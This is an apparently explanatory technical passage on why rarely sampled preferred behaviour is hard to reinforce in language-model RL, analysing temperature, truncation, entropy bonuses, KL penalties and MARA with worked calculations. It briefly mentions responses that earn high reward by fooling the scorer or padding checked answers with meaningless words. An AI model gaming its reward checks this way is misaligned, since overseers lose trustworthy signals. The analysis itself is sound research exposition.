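# Sampling temperature, entropy regularisation and asymmetric clipping as ways to reach rarely sampled preferred behaviour in language models

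## Why behaviour that is rarely sampled is hard to reinforce

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on its own output. The model generates replies to a set of prompts, a scoring procedure rates them, and an update makes the better replies more probable and the worse ones less so. Training can reinforce only behaviour that appears in these replies, so behaviour that the model almost never produces is rarely reinforced, however much people would prefer it. Developers commonly respond by sampling at a higher temperature, adding an entropy bonus (a reward for randomness) to the training objective, or loosening the limit on how far a single update may raise a token's probability. These methods are meant to make the output more varied, but it still may not include the behaviour that the developers want.

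Suppose an assistant asks a clarifying question in 1 of 10,000 replies to ambiguous requests, and guesses what the user meant in the rest. People who compare the two kinds of reply prefer the question, so training has to raise its frequency from 1 in 10,000 to most of the time.

### Tokens, logits and entropy

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

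p(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

Softmax exponentiates logits, so adding a fixed amount to a token's logit multiplies its odds by a fixed factor. If a token has a single rival and a 1 in 10,000 chance of being sampled, its logit is 9.2 below the rival's, and training has to close that gap to make the two equally likely.

In reinforcement learning, the language model is a policy, meaning a probability distribution over the next token and therefore over whole replies. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the reward as typically arriving only when the reply is complete.

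The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a behaviour can be rare because of one very unlikely token or several moderately unlikely ones. For example, a clarifying question may depend on an opening word with a probability of 1 in 10,000, after which the rest follows almost automatically. It may instead need four choices in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10, which gives the same overall probability. The probability drops quickly as the chain gets longer, and Yang and colleagues note that the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the length of the reasoning.

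Entropy measures how spread out the next-token distribution is:

H = −Σ_a p(a) ln p(a)

The entropy H is the average surprise of a sampled token. H is zero when the model gives one token a probability of 1, and 0.69 when it gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each.

### What a policy gradient does with a rare action

Policy-gradient methods sample an action, observe its reward, and move the model's parameters so as to make that action more likely if the reward beat some baseline and less likely if it did not. The difference between the reward and the average is the advantage. For a single choice among several actions, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the average effect of one step on the logit of action a:

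expected change in z_a = η · p(a) · (r(a) − r̄)

Here η is the step size, r(a) is the reward for the action and r̄ is the average reward under the current policy. The factor p(a) makes rare actions hard to reinforce. Suppose the clarifying question earns a reward of 1 and every guess earns 0. If the question has a probability of one half, the expected change in its logit is 0.25η. If its probability is 1 in 10,000, the expected change is about 0.0001η, which is 2,500 times smaller, even though the question is an equally good reply in both cases.

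*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) derives the expected change in the logit of an action a. When the policy samples a, the logit changes by η times the advantage of a times (1 − p(a)). When it samples another action b, the logit of a changes by −η times the advantage of b times p(a). The expected change is the average of these cases, weighted by how often each happens. Because the advantages average to zero under the policy, most of the terms cancel, leaving η times p(a) times the advantage of a.

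The factor (1 − p(a)) makes the update on a sampled action larger when that action was unlikely (*Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, 2025). A rare action therefore gets a large update whenever it is sampled, but it is hard to reinforce because this seldom happens.

Mei and colleagues give an example of how small the gradient can become when the best action is rarely sampled. Three actions earn rewards of 5, 4 and 4. The best action has a tiny probability, and the other two share the rest almost equally. The policy's expected reward is then nearly 1 point below the best possible reward, which is about as large as the shortfall can be. If the best action has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the gradient has a length of roughly 0.00012.

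They also prove that, with exact gradients, softmax policy gradient eventually reaches the best action from any starting point. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their bound on the shortfall after t steps is 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the best action has along the way. If c is 1 in 10,000, the bound is at least 1, and therefore uninformative, until t passes 100 million. This is a worst-case bound, and actual progress can be faster. For instance, if only the rare action earns any reward, the time needed to double its probability is inversely proportional to that probability, so a behaviour ten times rarer takes about ten times as long.

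Learning the best action takes longer when there is a decent alternative, such as a well-written guess in the assistant's case. Mei and colleagues consider three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, where the worst action starts with a probability of 94%. If the best action starts at 5% and the runner-up at 1%, learning converges quickly. If those two figures are swapped, learning takes longer because, under the formula, the runner-up's logit rises more than four times as fast as the best action's on the first step.

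Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, find the same pattern when they sample actions instead of using exact gradients. In their three-action example, the probability of the rare best action barely changes at first, while a common and fairly good action comes to dominate. The best action's probability starts to rise only when the common action nears saturation, and only if training continues long enough for the best action to be sampled.

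This analysis assumes that each choice has its own logits. A real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so reinforcing a clarifying question on one prompt may make such questions more likely on others. The formula is therefore more useful for predicting how the signal scales with probability than for predicting how many steps a given model will need.

### Where the samples come from in practice

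Much recent training for mathematics and programming uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the trainer samples a group of rollouts, say 16, scores them, and computes

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO often uses many more samples per prompt than earlier methods because the advantage depends entirely on how a rollout compares with the others sampled for the same prompt.

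GRPO gives a large advantage to a lone success in a group. If one rollout in 16 earns 1 and the others earn 0, the success gets an advantage of about 3.9, compared with 1.0 for each success when half the group succeeds. But if all 16 rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no gradient. For example, if the model guesses in all 16 rollouts and every guess scores 0, the group does not reinforce asking clarifying questions.

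Preference tuning is used when no program can check the answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and developers train a reward model to predict those comparisons. They then use a policy-gradient method to train the policy to increase the predicted reward. A KL penalty usually discourages the policy from moving away from a fixed reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) (DPO) removes the reinforcement-learning stage and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs with a cross-entropy loss. The loss still includes the reference model, which implicitly imposes the KL penalty, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains.

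Clarifying questions are just as rare in pairs drawn from the assistant's own replies. Ten thousand pairs contain 20,000 replies, about two of which are clarifying questions. A developer could avoid the sampling problem by writing some by hand, but that requires knowing in advance what the missing behaviour looks like.

Unlike a pass-or-fail check, a reward model gives different scores to different guesses, so a group of 16 guesses no longer has zero gradient. But that gradient only favours better guesses over worse ones. Yao and colleagues observe that reinforcing one sampled token takes probability from all the others, including good ones. Training on a batch that contains no clarifying questions can therefore make them rarer.

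### How often a batch contains the behaviour

*DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives a realistic batch size of 512 prompts with 16 responses each, or 8,192 rollouts. In the most favourable case, all 512 prompts are ambiguous and call for a clarifying question.

| Probability of the behaviour | Groups of 16 with at least one instance | Average number per batch | Batches with none |
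|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 0.8 | 44% |
| 3 in 10,000 | 0.48% | 2.5 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 0.008 | 99% |
| 3 in 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.025 | 98% |

When the behaviour has a probability of 1 in 10,000, nearly half of all batches contain no instance of it. Tripling that probability triples the average count per batch and reduces the share of batches without an instance to about one in eleven. At one in a million, the same tripling shortens the average wait for an instance from about 122 batches to about 41, and the batches in between train the model on other behaviour.

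*DAPO* takes the brute-force approach of sampling more: it discards prompts whose responses are all correct or all incorrect and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. This works well for problems the model solves occasionally. If only the clarifying question earned reward, filling one batch of 512 mixed groups would require sampling about 320,000 groups, or 5 million replies.

### Entropy collapse

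The probability of sampling a rare behaviour changes during training, and may well fall. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, report that in runs without countermeasures, policy entropy repeatedly dropped sharply early on and performance then levelled off. They fit the relation between performance R and entropy H with the curve R = −a·e^H + b, which caps performance at b − a when entropy reaches zero. *DAPO* describes this entropy collapse as well, reporting that the sampled responses to some prompts become nearly identical. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) notes that group-relative advantages then distinguish less between responses, and training stagnates.

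Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, trace the collapse to sampling. Reinforcing a likely token narrows the distribution, while reinforcing an unlikely one widens it. Because the rollouts are sampled from the policy, most tokens in a successful response are likely ones, and these receive most of the reinforcement. As the distribution narrows, unlikely tokens appear even less often in the next batch, which increases the imbalance. If the probability of the clarifying question falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, the question goes from appearing nearly once per batch to once every twelve batches.

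*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) argues that higher entropy is neither necessary nor sufficient for better training. Entropy can fall because the model has dropped errors or redundant phrasing, and entropy that stays high can reflect uncertainty within failing responses. In the paper's comparison, Clip-Cov, which Cui and colleagues designed to prevent entropy collapse, finished with one of the lowest entropy values and one of the highest accuracies. Entropy is also a poor measure of any single rare behaviour. A token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 contributes about 0.0009 to H, so the clarifying question could vanish without a visible dip in the entropy curve.

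### The three remedies

To sample at a higher temperature, the trainer divides every logit by a number T greater than 1 before the softmax. This shrinks the gaps between logits and shifts probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones.

An entropy bonus adds the policy's token entropy, multiplied by a coefficient, to the expected reward in the training objective. A policy that becomes more certain therefore improves on this objective only if its expected reward rises by more than the entropy term falls.

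PPO and GRPO normally stop reinforcing a token once its probability exceeds 1.2 times its value at sampling time. Clip-higher, which *DAPO* introduced, raises that bound to 1.28 and leaves the lower bound unchanged.

The entropy bonus comes from earlier reinforcement learning work on problems unrelated to language. Williams and Peng (1991), in *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, added entropy maximisation to REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, and found that it did especially well on more hierarchically organised tasks. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the bonus in their A3C algorithm, which they tested on Atari games among other tasks. They found that it improved exploration by discouraging premature convergence to suboptimal deterministic policies. *Proximal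 Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced PPO, kept the bonus as an optional term for the same purpose, and it passed from PPO into language-model training. A language model chooses among about a hundred thousand tokens, nearly all of them wrong at any given point in a sentence, whereas an Atari controller offers at most 18 actions and a random one is often harmless.

That difference matters for judging all three remedies, because each acts on tokens in general rather than on clarifying questions specifically. For each remedy, we need to know how much it multiplies the probability of a clarifying question and what else it makes more likely. Tripling the probability is well worth having at 1 in 10,000 but close to useless at 1 in a million, where matching the first row of the table would take a factor of 100. A remedy that raises the probability of an improbable but sensible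 opening word can also raise the probability of the many improbable tokens that make no sense in context, and a reply of several hundred tokens gives those several hundred chances to appear.

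## Calculation: what a higher temperature gives a rare behaviour

A token's logit equals the logarithm of its probability plus a constant that all tokens share. When the sampler divides the logits by a temperature T, exp(z_a/T) therefore equals p(a)^(1/T) times a common factor. The factor cancels in the softmax, which leaves

p_T(a) = p(a)^(1/T) / Z, where Z = Σ_b p(b)^(1/T)

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that heating a single next-token distribution in this way raises its entropy and never changes the order of the tokens. A higher temperature can bring a rare token closer to its rivals, but it can't put that token ahead of them. Dividing by the original probability gives the factor by which a token gains:

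gain = p(a)^−(1 − 1/T) / Z

Z is the same for every token, and when T is above 1 the other part grows as p(a) shrinks. The rarest tokens therefore gain the most, so noise tokens, which make no sense in context, gain more than an unusual but sensible opening word.

### A worked example

Suppose that at the start of a reply one token has a probability of 0.90 and twenty plausible alternatives have 0.0049 each. The preferred opening token, which leads into a clarifying question, has 0.001. The remaining 100,000 tokens are noise and share the last 0.001 equally, so each has a probability of 1 in 100 million.

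| | T = 1 | T = 1.2 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely token | 0.900 | 0.777 | 0.470 | 0.077 |
| Twenty plausible alternatives together | 0.098 | 0.202 | 0.291 | 0.113 |
| Preferred token | 0.0010 | 0.0027 | 0.0050 | 0.0026 |
| 100,000 noise tokens together | 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.234 | 0.808 |
| Preferred token, then 100 tokens without noise | 9.0 in 10,000 | 4.2 in 10,000 | 1 in 75 trillion | practically 0 |

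At T = 1.2 the preferred token becomes 2.7 times as likely and the noise 18 times as likely. At T = 1.5 the factors are 5 and 234.

There is also a limit to how much a higher temperature can raise the preferred token's probability. A token's probability rises with temperature only while its log-probability is below the average for the tokens being sampled. Once noise makes up enough of the samples, the preferred token is no longer below that average, and raising the temperature further makes it less likely. In this example its probability peaks near T = 1.54, at 5.1 times its value at T = 1. If its original probability were one in a million, the best temperature would multiply it by about 84, still less than the factor of 100 needed to reach 1 in 10,000. At that temperature, about 70% of sampled tokens would be noise.

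The last row of the table assumes that the preferred token must be followed by 100 tokens free of noise, with the same noise share at every position. The chance that all 100 are free of noise is 0.999^100, or 90%, at T = 1. It falls to 16% at T = 1.2, which more than cancels the higher chance of sampling the preferred token at the opening. Raising the temperature increases the overall chance of success only if the rest of the reply is at most 56 tokens long at T = 1.2, or six at T = 1.5.

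### Heating only the opening

If the sampler raises the temperature for only the first token and uses T = 1 for the rest, the probability of sampling the preferred token followed by 100 clean ones is 24 in 10,000 at a first-token temperature of 1.2 and 46 in 10,000 at 1.5. This keeps nearly all of the gain from the higher temperature, because noise becomes more likely at only one token.

This works when the behaviour depends on one early token. A behaviour that needs four choices in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10 against a single rival, also becomes more likely, provided that the sampler raises the temperature at all four positions. At T = 1.5, ignoring noise, it becomes 12 times as likely, while a single token with the same overall probability of 1 in 10,000 becomes 21 times as likely.

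Other behaviours are rare because the model must choose the likely token many times in a row, as in a long calculation. A reply that needs the token with probability 0.90 at 66 successive positions has a probability of about 1 in 1,000 at T = 1. At T = 1.2 the reply's probability drops to about 6 in 100 million, mainly because the plausible alternatives become more likely, rather than because of noise.

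In *Let it Calm*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a schedule that starts at T = 1.2 and cools as the reply gets longer. They tested it on Qwen2.5 models with no further training, and majority votes over several sampled answers were more accurate than with a fixed temperature for most numbers of samples. With their settings, however, the temperature falls below 1 after four or five tokens and reaches 0.1 by the nineteenth, so the low temperature over the rest of the reply may account for much of the improvement. In their other experiment, which better isolates the effect of position, branching a reply early gave more accurate majority votes than branching it late, but they did not count rare answers in either experiment.

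*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that lowering the temperature from T = 10 to T = 1.2 over the first 50 tokens produced less variety in sentiment and topic than a constant 1.2. This is weak evidence against slightly raising the temperature for the first tokens, because T = 10 is far outside the useful range. In the worked example, 99.9% of the tokens sampled at T = 10 would be noise.

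### Heating tokens and heating whole responses

Sequence-level temperature applies the formula for p_T to whole responses, so p(x) is the probability of a complete response x and Z is a sum over all possible responses. Ordinary samplers use token-level temperature, which flattens each next-token distribution separately. The two generally give different results.

Suppose a response has two steps. The first token is "a" with probability 0.7 or "b" with probability 0.3. After "a", one continuation has a probability of 0.5 and fifty others have 0.01 each. After "b", only one continuation is possible.

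| Response | Original | Token-level, T = 1.5 | Sequence-level, T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" and its main continuation | 35% | 14% | 18% |
| "b" and its only continuation | 30% | 36% | 16% |
| "a" and any of the fifty others, together | 35% | 50% | 66% |

Token-level heating reverses the order of the two leading responses, while sequence-level heating preserves it. The response that begins with "a" loses probability at the first step and again at the second, where token-level heating shifts probability to many alternatives. The response that begins with "b" loses none at its second step because it has no alternatives there.

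Token-level temperature gives a response the probability p(x)^(1/T) divided by the product of the normalising constants Z at each step (*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, 2026). These constants depend on the tokens chosen so far, so two responses can have different divisors and their order of probability can change. Sequence-level temperature keeps the order the same, because it raises every response's probability to the same positive power and divides by the same constant.

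Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, describe the same problem at lower temperatures. In their example, a model chooses between "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door", each with a probability of 0.3, and gives irrelevant answers the remaining 0.1. Lowering the token-level temperature removes the irrelevant answers, but it also favours the two "tap" actions, because they share a first token and their probabilities add up there. Lowering the sequence-level temperature would leave the three actions equally likely. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, explain that token-level temperature adds up the probabilities of all continuations before applying the exponent, while sequence-level temperature applies the exponent to each continuation before adding.

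Raising the token-level temperature can make whole responses less varied. Mattei and Loureiro construct a model with two binary tokens in which the entropy of the full response falls by only about 2% as the temperature rises from roughly 0.1 to 0.6. These temperatures are well below those that developers use to find rare behaviour, and the paper leaves open whether real language models show anything similar.

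Exact sequence-level sampling is impractical because Z sums over every possible response. Shih and colleagues fine-tune a model to approximate this sampling. Karan and Du repeatedly resample parts of a response, accepting or rejecting each change according to its probability. Soft Preference Learning, a preference-tuning method, builds a sequence-level temperature into its training objective.

Sequence-level heating preserves the order of responses, but it still adds noise. In the two-step example, it gives the fifty unlikely responses more probability than token-level heating does. In the earlier table, every position has the same distribution whatever came before, so the two methods are identical and add the same amount of noise.

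### Deleting the tail before sampling

Developers often combine a high temperature with truncation, in which the sampler deletes unlikely tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced top-p, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p, which keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's.

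Here is what typical settings do to the worked example when the sampler heats first and truncates afterwards:

| Rule | Preferred, T = 1.2 | Noise, T = 1.2 | Preferred, T = 1.5 | Noise, T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0027 | 0.018 | 0.0050 | 0.23 |
| Top-p, 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.0053 | 0.19 |
| Min-p, 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Min-p, 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.0066 | 0 |
| Top-k, 40 | 0.0027 | below 0.0001 | 0.0066 | below 0.0001 |

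Top-p at 0.95 removes the preferred token at T = 1.2 and keeps it at T = 1.5, along with most of the noise. Min-p at 0.05 removes every token except the most likely one. At T = 1 the preferred token has 1/900 of the top token's probability, so it passes this threshold only when (1/900)^(1/T) is at least 0.05, which requires T to be 2.27 or higher. Min-p at 0.01 keeps the preferred token and removes all the noise at T = 1.5, but it removes the preferred token at T = 1.2.

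If the sampler truncates before applying temperature, a token it removes cannot be sampled at any temperature. Some newer rules, such as *Top-nσ* (2024) and *Min-k Sampling* (2026), use the logits to choose which tokens to keep, in a way that does not depend on temperature. Under these rules, raising the temperature does not let in more noise, but it also cannot make a preferred token available if that token falls below the cutoff.

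Top-k does well in the table because the example has an unrealistic gap in probability. The preferred token ranks 22nd, and every token below it is 100,000 times less likely. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) finds that among a model's top-ranked tokens, probability falls roughly as a power of rank, r^−α, and that sampling at temperature T changes the exponent to α/T. This decline is smooth, with no gap in which to place a threshold. *Top-nσ* does describe a separate noisy region, where the logits of most of the vocabulary follow a bell curve, but it adds that high temperatures narrow the distance between this region and the informative tokens.

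In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a sentence explains that a rainbow results from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something, and the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3% as the next word. "Water" and "sunshine" have about 0.1% each. At T = 3 they rise to 3.4% and 2.9%, and min-p deletes both. "Sunshine" would have been a reasonable word and "water" a mistake, but "water" is slightly more likely, so any probability threshold that keeps "sunshine" also keeps "water".

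### Measured coherence at high temperatures

Nguyen and colleagues tested these rules on Mistral 7B, a small open model, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Rule | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 | T = 2.0 | T = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | 29.6 | 17.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p | 36.1 | 27.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Min-p | 35.2 | 30.9 | 18.4 | 6.2 | 0 |

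Without truncation, the model solves nothing at T = 1.5. With min-p, it keeps about half of its accuracy at that temperature but loses most of it by T = 2. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test with four options per question, the paper's min-p scores fall from 29% at T = 0.7 to 25%, the score expected from guessing, at T = 3. These scores show that the model kept producing answers in a usable form, but they show little about its reasoning.

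Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, dispute the claim that min-p is a better sampler. They ran nine models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, on GSM8K at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, and compared each sampler's best score when all had the same number of settings to try. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others. They also reanalysed the original study's human ratings of short stories, because the first version of that study had left out a third of the scores. After correction for multiple tests, min-p's advantage was statistically significant in only one of twelve comparisons with other samplers.

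The two sets of GSM8K results are compatible. Schaeffer and colleagues compared the rules, each at its best temperature, which suits a developer who wants the most accurate answers. Someone looking for rare behaviour may have a reason to sample at a higher temperature, and at a fixed high temperature min-p preserves more accuracy. The human ratings give less reason to expect much from raising the temperature. With min-p at 0.05, the average diversity rating was 7.7 out of 10 at T = 1, 8.0 at T = 2 and 7.7 at T = 3. That study applied min-p before temperature, so any token that min-p removed at T = 1 was also excluded at the higher temperatures.

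Models differ in how much accuracy they lose at higher temperatures. In a larger comparison, *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) tested thirteen open models of up to 12 billion parameters on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice test. Between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, and the other seven lost at most 10. In the six fragile models, the share of replies that ran to the length limit or never gave an answer rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share of wrong answers did not rise. A labelling model classed every sampled Llama-3.1-8B reply that hit the limit at T = 1.3 as degenerate text. Hermes-3, which has the same base model but different post-training, lost half as much accuracy as Llama-3.1-8B.

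These figures allow a rough check on the worked example. Llama-3.1-8B's replies hit the length limit 75 percentage points more often at T = 1.3, and a typical MMLU-Pro reply was about 400 tokens long. If each token had the same chance of derailing the reply, that chance would be about 0.35%. The worked example's noise share of 5% at T = 1.3 is therefore much more pessimistic than the estimate for even this fragile model. At 0.35% per token, the preferred token's 3.7-fold gain at T = 1.3 would outweigh the derailments for replies of up to about 370 tokens. In the seven robust models, it would outweigh them for replies of up to several thousand tokens. Raising the temperature for a whole reply may therefore be worthwhile for short answers from a robust model, but counterproductive for long reasoning from a fragile one.

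Once a reply goes wrong, it rarely recovers. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (Du, Yang and Welleck, 2025) reports that token entropy rose slowly and then sharply as temperature increased. When the model instead had to follow text generated by always choosing the most likely token, entropy stayed low at the same temperatures, so most of the jump came from the model continuing its own damaged text. The researchers reproduced the curve in a simulation with 10 proper and 30,000 improper tokens, in which each improper token makes another more likely. When they sampled 128 answers per problem, most general-purpose models did best at temperatures between 0.5 and 0.7, and models fine-tuned for the task at 0.9 to 1.1.

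Truncation recovers much of the lost accuracy. In La Rosa's tests on four fragile models at T = 1.3, the best truncation rule for each model and task brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at T = 0.7. On models that had kept their accuracy, truncation made no difference at T = 0.7 or T = 1.0.

Truncation does not protect against errors that are plausible in context. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) took 100 maths solutions that Llama-3.1-8B had got right and replaced individual numbers with others that were likely under the model. In one solution, changing the price of a pair of football boots from 20 to 30 changed the final answer from 115 to 105. Both prices pass any reasonable truncation threshold. They trained a small classifier to recognise such positions from the model's internal activations, then took the most likely token at those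 positions and sampled freely elsewhere. Combined with min-p, this method gave more accurate answers for the same amount of variety, especially at high temperatures.

These tests mostly measure the drawbacks of a higher temperature. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) compares its benefit with that of training for diversity, using Llama-3.1-8B. Raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.2 made stories more varied, but an ordinary version of the model at 1.2 still produced less varied stories than a version trained for diversity did at 0.8.

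## Theory: what entropy bonuses and KL penalties aim for, and what the search costs

A higher temperature changes what the model samples, whereas an entropy bonus or a KL penalty changes the training objective. For either term, a short calculation gives the policy that would maximise the objective, and so how common a rare behaviour would become if training reached that policy. Actual training can stop far short of it because training has to find the behaviour by sampling.

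### The optimum under a KL penalty

Suppose a trainer maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here y is a complete response to a given prompt and β is the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a short proof, which rewrites the objective as

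J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so J is highest there. (Direct Preference Optimization starts from the same formula and infers the reward from preference pairs.)

Dividing the probability of one response by that of another removes Z:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

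The penalty therefore preserves the original odds between responses that earn equal rewards, and a reward lead multiplies those odds by a factor that grows exponentially with the lead. The same holds for a whole behaviour if all its responses earn the same reward. The table shows the final probability of a rare behaviour when every other response earns the same lower reward.

| β | Starts at 1 in 10,000, lead of 1 | Starts at 1 in a million, lead of 1 | Starts at 1 in a million, lead of 0.1 | Starts at 1 in a million, no lead |
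|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69% | 2.2% | 2.7 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 0.05 | above 99.9% | 99.8% | 7.4 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 0.01 | practically 100% | practically 100% | 2.2% | 1 in a million |
| 0.001 | practically 100% | practically 100% | practically 100% | 1 in a million |

The optimal policy's probability of a rare behaviour changes sharply with the KL coefficient β. A one-in-a-million behaviour with a reward lead of 1 reaches 50% when β is 0.072, and halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises it from about 2% to over 99%. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, a lead of 0.014 is enough to bring the behaviour to 50%. If a reward model reliably scores clarifying questions even slightly above guesses, a weak KL penalty does not prevent the optimal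 policy from favouring them.

### Adding an entropy bonus

Now add α times the entropy of the policy's whole-response distribution to the objective. The KL penalty already contains an entropy term, because −KL(π ‖ π_ref) equals the entropy of π plus the average of ln π_ref, a decomposition that *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) spells out. The new optimum is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(α+β)) · exp(r(y)/(α+β))

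*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) derives a more general formula for two reference models, which reduces to this one when the second is uniform. In that uniform case, the right-hand side is π* raised to the power 1/T, with T = 1 + α/β. At the optimum, an entropy bonus therefore has the same effect as sampling from the KL-penalised optimum at a sequence-level temperature of T, and it does not change how responses rank by probability.

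For example, let α equal β, so that T is 2, and suppose there are only two possible responses, one rare and one common. If the rare response has a reward lead of 1 and β = 0.1, the entropy bonus raises its probability from 2.2% to 13%. With β = 0.05, the bonus lowers its probability from 99.8% to 96%, because the response is already the more likely one and the bonus makes the two probabilities more equal. If the rewards are equal, the bonus raises its probability from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000.

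Without a KL penalty, the optimum is proportional to exp(r/α) and no longer depends on the reference model. Equally rewarded responses become equally likely, however rare they once were, but only the reward now separates sense from nonsense. The entropy of the response distribution is the sum of the token entropies along a response, averaged over responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a completely random 100-token response has an entropy of 1,151. A coefficient of 0.001 turns this into a bonus of 1.15, which exceeds the reward of 1 for always giving the same correct answer. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 reverses the ranking. If the reference model gives each noise token a probability of 1 in 100 million, as in the worked example for temperature, the penalty on the random response is 0.69 and its net score falls to 0.46.

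### Why the optimum can itself be collapsed

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the loss of variety during reinforcement learning is often what the objective specifies, and would occur even with unlimited computing power and a perfect optimiser. The odds formula gives two reasons. First, a small β turns small reward differences into very large differences in probability. At β = 0.001, a reward lead of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 10^43. An entropy bonus used alone has the same effect when its coefficient is small. Second, lowering β does not change the relative odds of answers with equal rewards. In RLVR every correct answer usually earns 1, so an unusual correct solution stays as rare relative to the usual one as it was in the reference model.

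*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It concludes that the policy cannot collapse, because π* gives a probability above zero to every response the reference model can produce. This guarantee is very weak, since a response with a probability of 10^−43 satisfies it but will in practice never be sampled.

The direction of the KL penalty also matters. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that research on RLVR has neglected alternative divergences as a remedy for models that improve on single attempts but get worse over several attempts. GX-Chen and colleagues consider the penalty's strength more important than its type, and show that reversing it, so that it measures the divergence of the reference from the policy, leaves the ratio between equally rewarded answers unchanged. But when the one-in-a-million behaviour has a reward lead,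 their formula for the reversed penalty raises it to about 90% at β = 0.1, compared with 2.2% under the usual penalty. The reversed penalty strongly penalises a policy that abandons common responses but barely penalises one that inflates a rare response, so it also offers little protection against a rare response that earns its high reward by fooling the scorer.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a correction called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). Among the sampled responses whose reward passes a threshold, the trainer picks the one that the reference model finds most likely and calls it the anchor z. Every other response y above the threshold then receives the reward

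r(z) + β ln(π_ref(z) / π_ref(y))

Substituting this into the formula for π* cancels π_ref(y), so all good responses become equally likely at the optimum. The adjustment can be small. With β = 0.001 and an anchor whose probability is 0.5, it adds 0.013 to the reward of a one-in-a-million response.

They tested MARA by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either "1" or "2", with a reward of 1 for each. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single answer, while many MARA runs produced both answers almost equally often. On open-ended chat prompts, using the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the gains were modest. MARA with the standard penalty produced 4.1 distinct kinds of answer per prompt, compared with 4.0 for both GRPO and the untrained model, a difference well within the margin of error. With the reversed penalty, it produced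 4.6.

MARA changes the target but does not make the search easier, because the trainer can only adjust the rewards of responses it has sampled. It also equalises the probabilities of individual responses, not of kinds of behaviour. If a program checks only the final answer, a correct solution with a meaningless word in the middle passes the threshold, and there are far more such solutions than clean ones. A perfectly optimised policy would therefore mostly write correct solutions containing meaningless words.

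### Collapse on the way to the optimum

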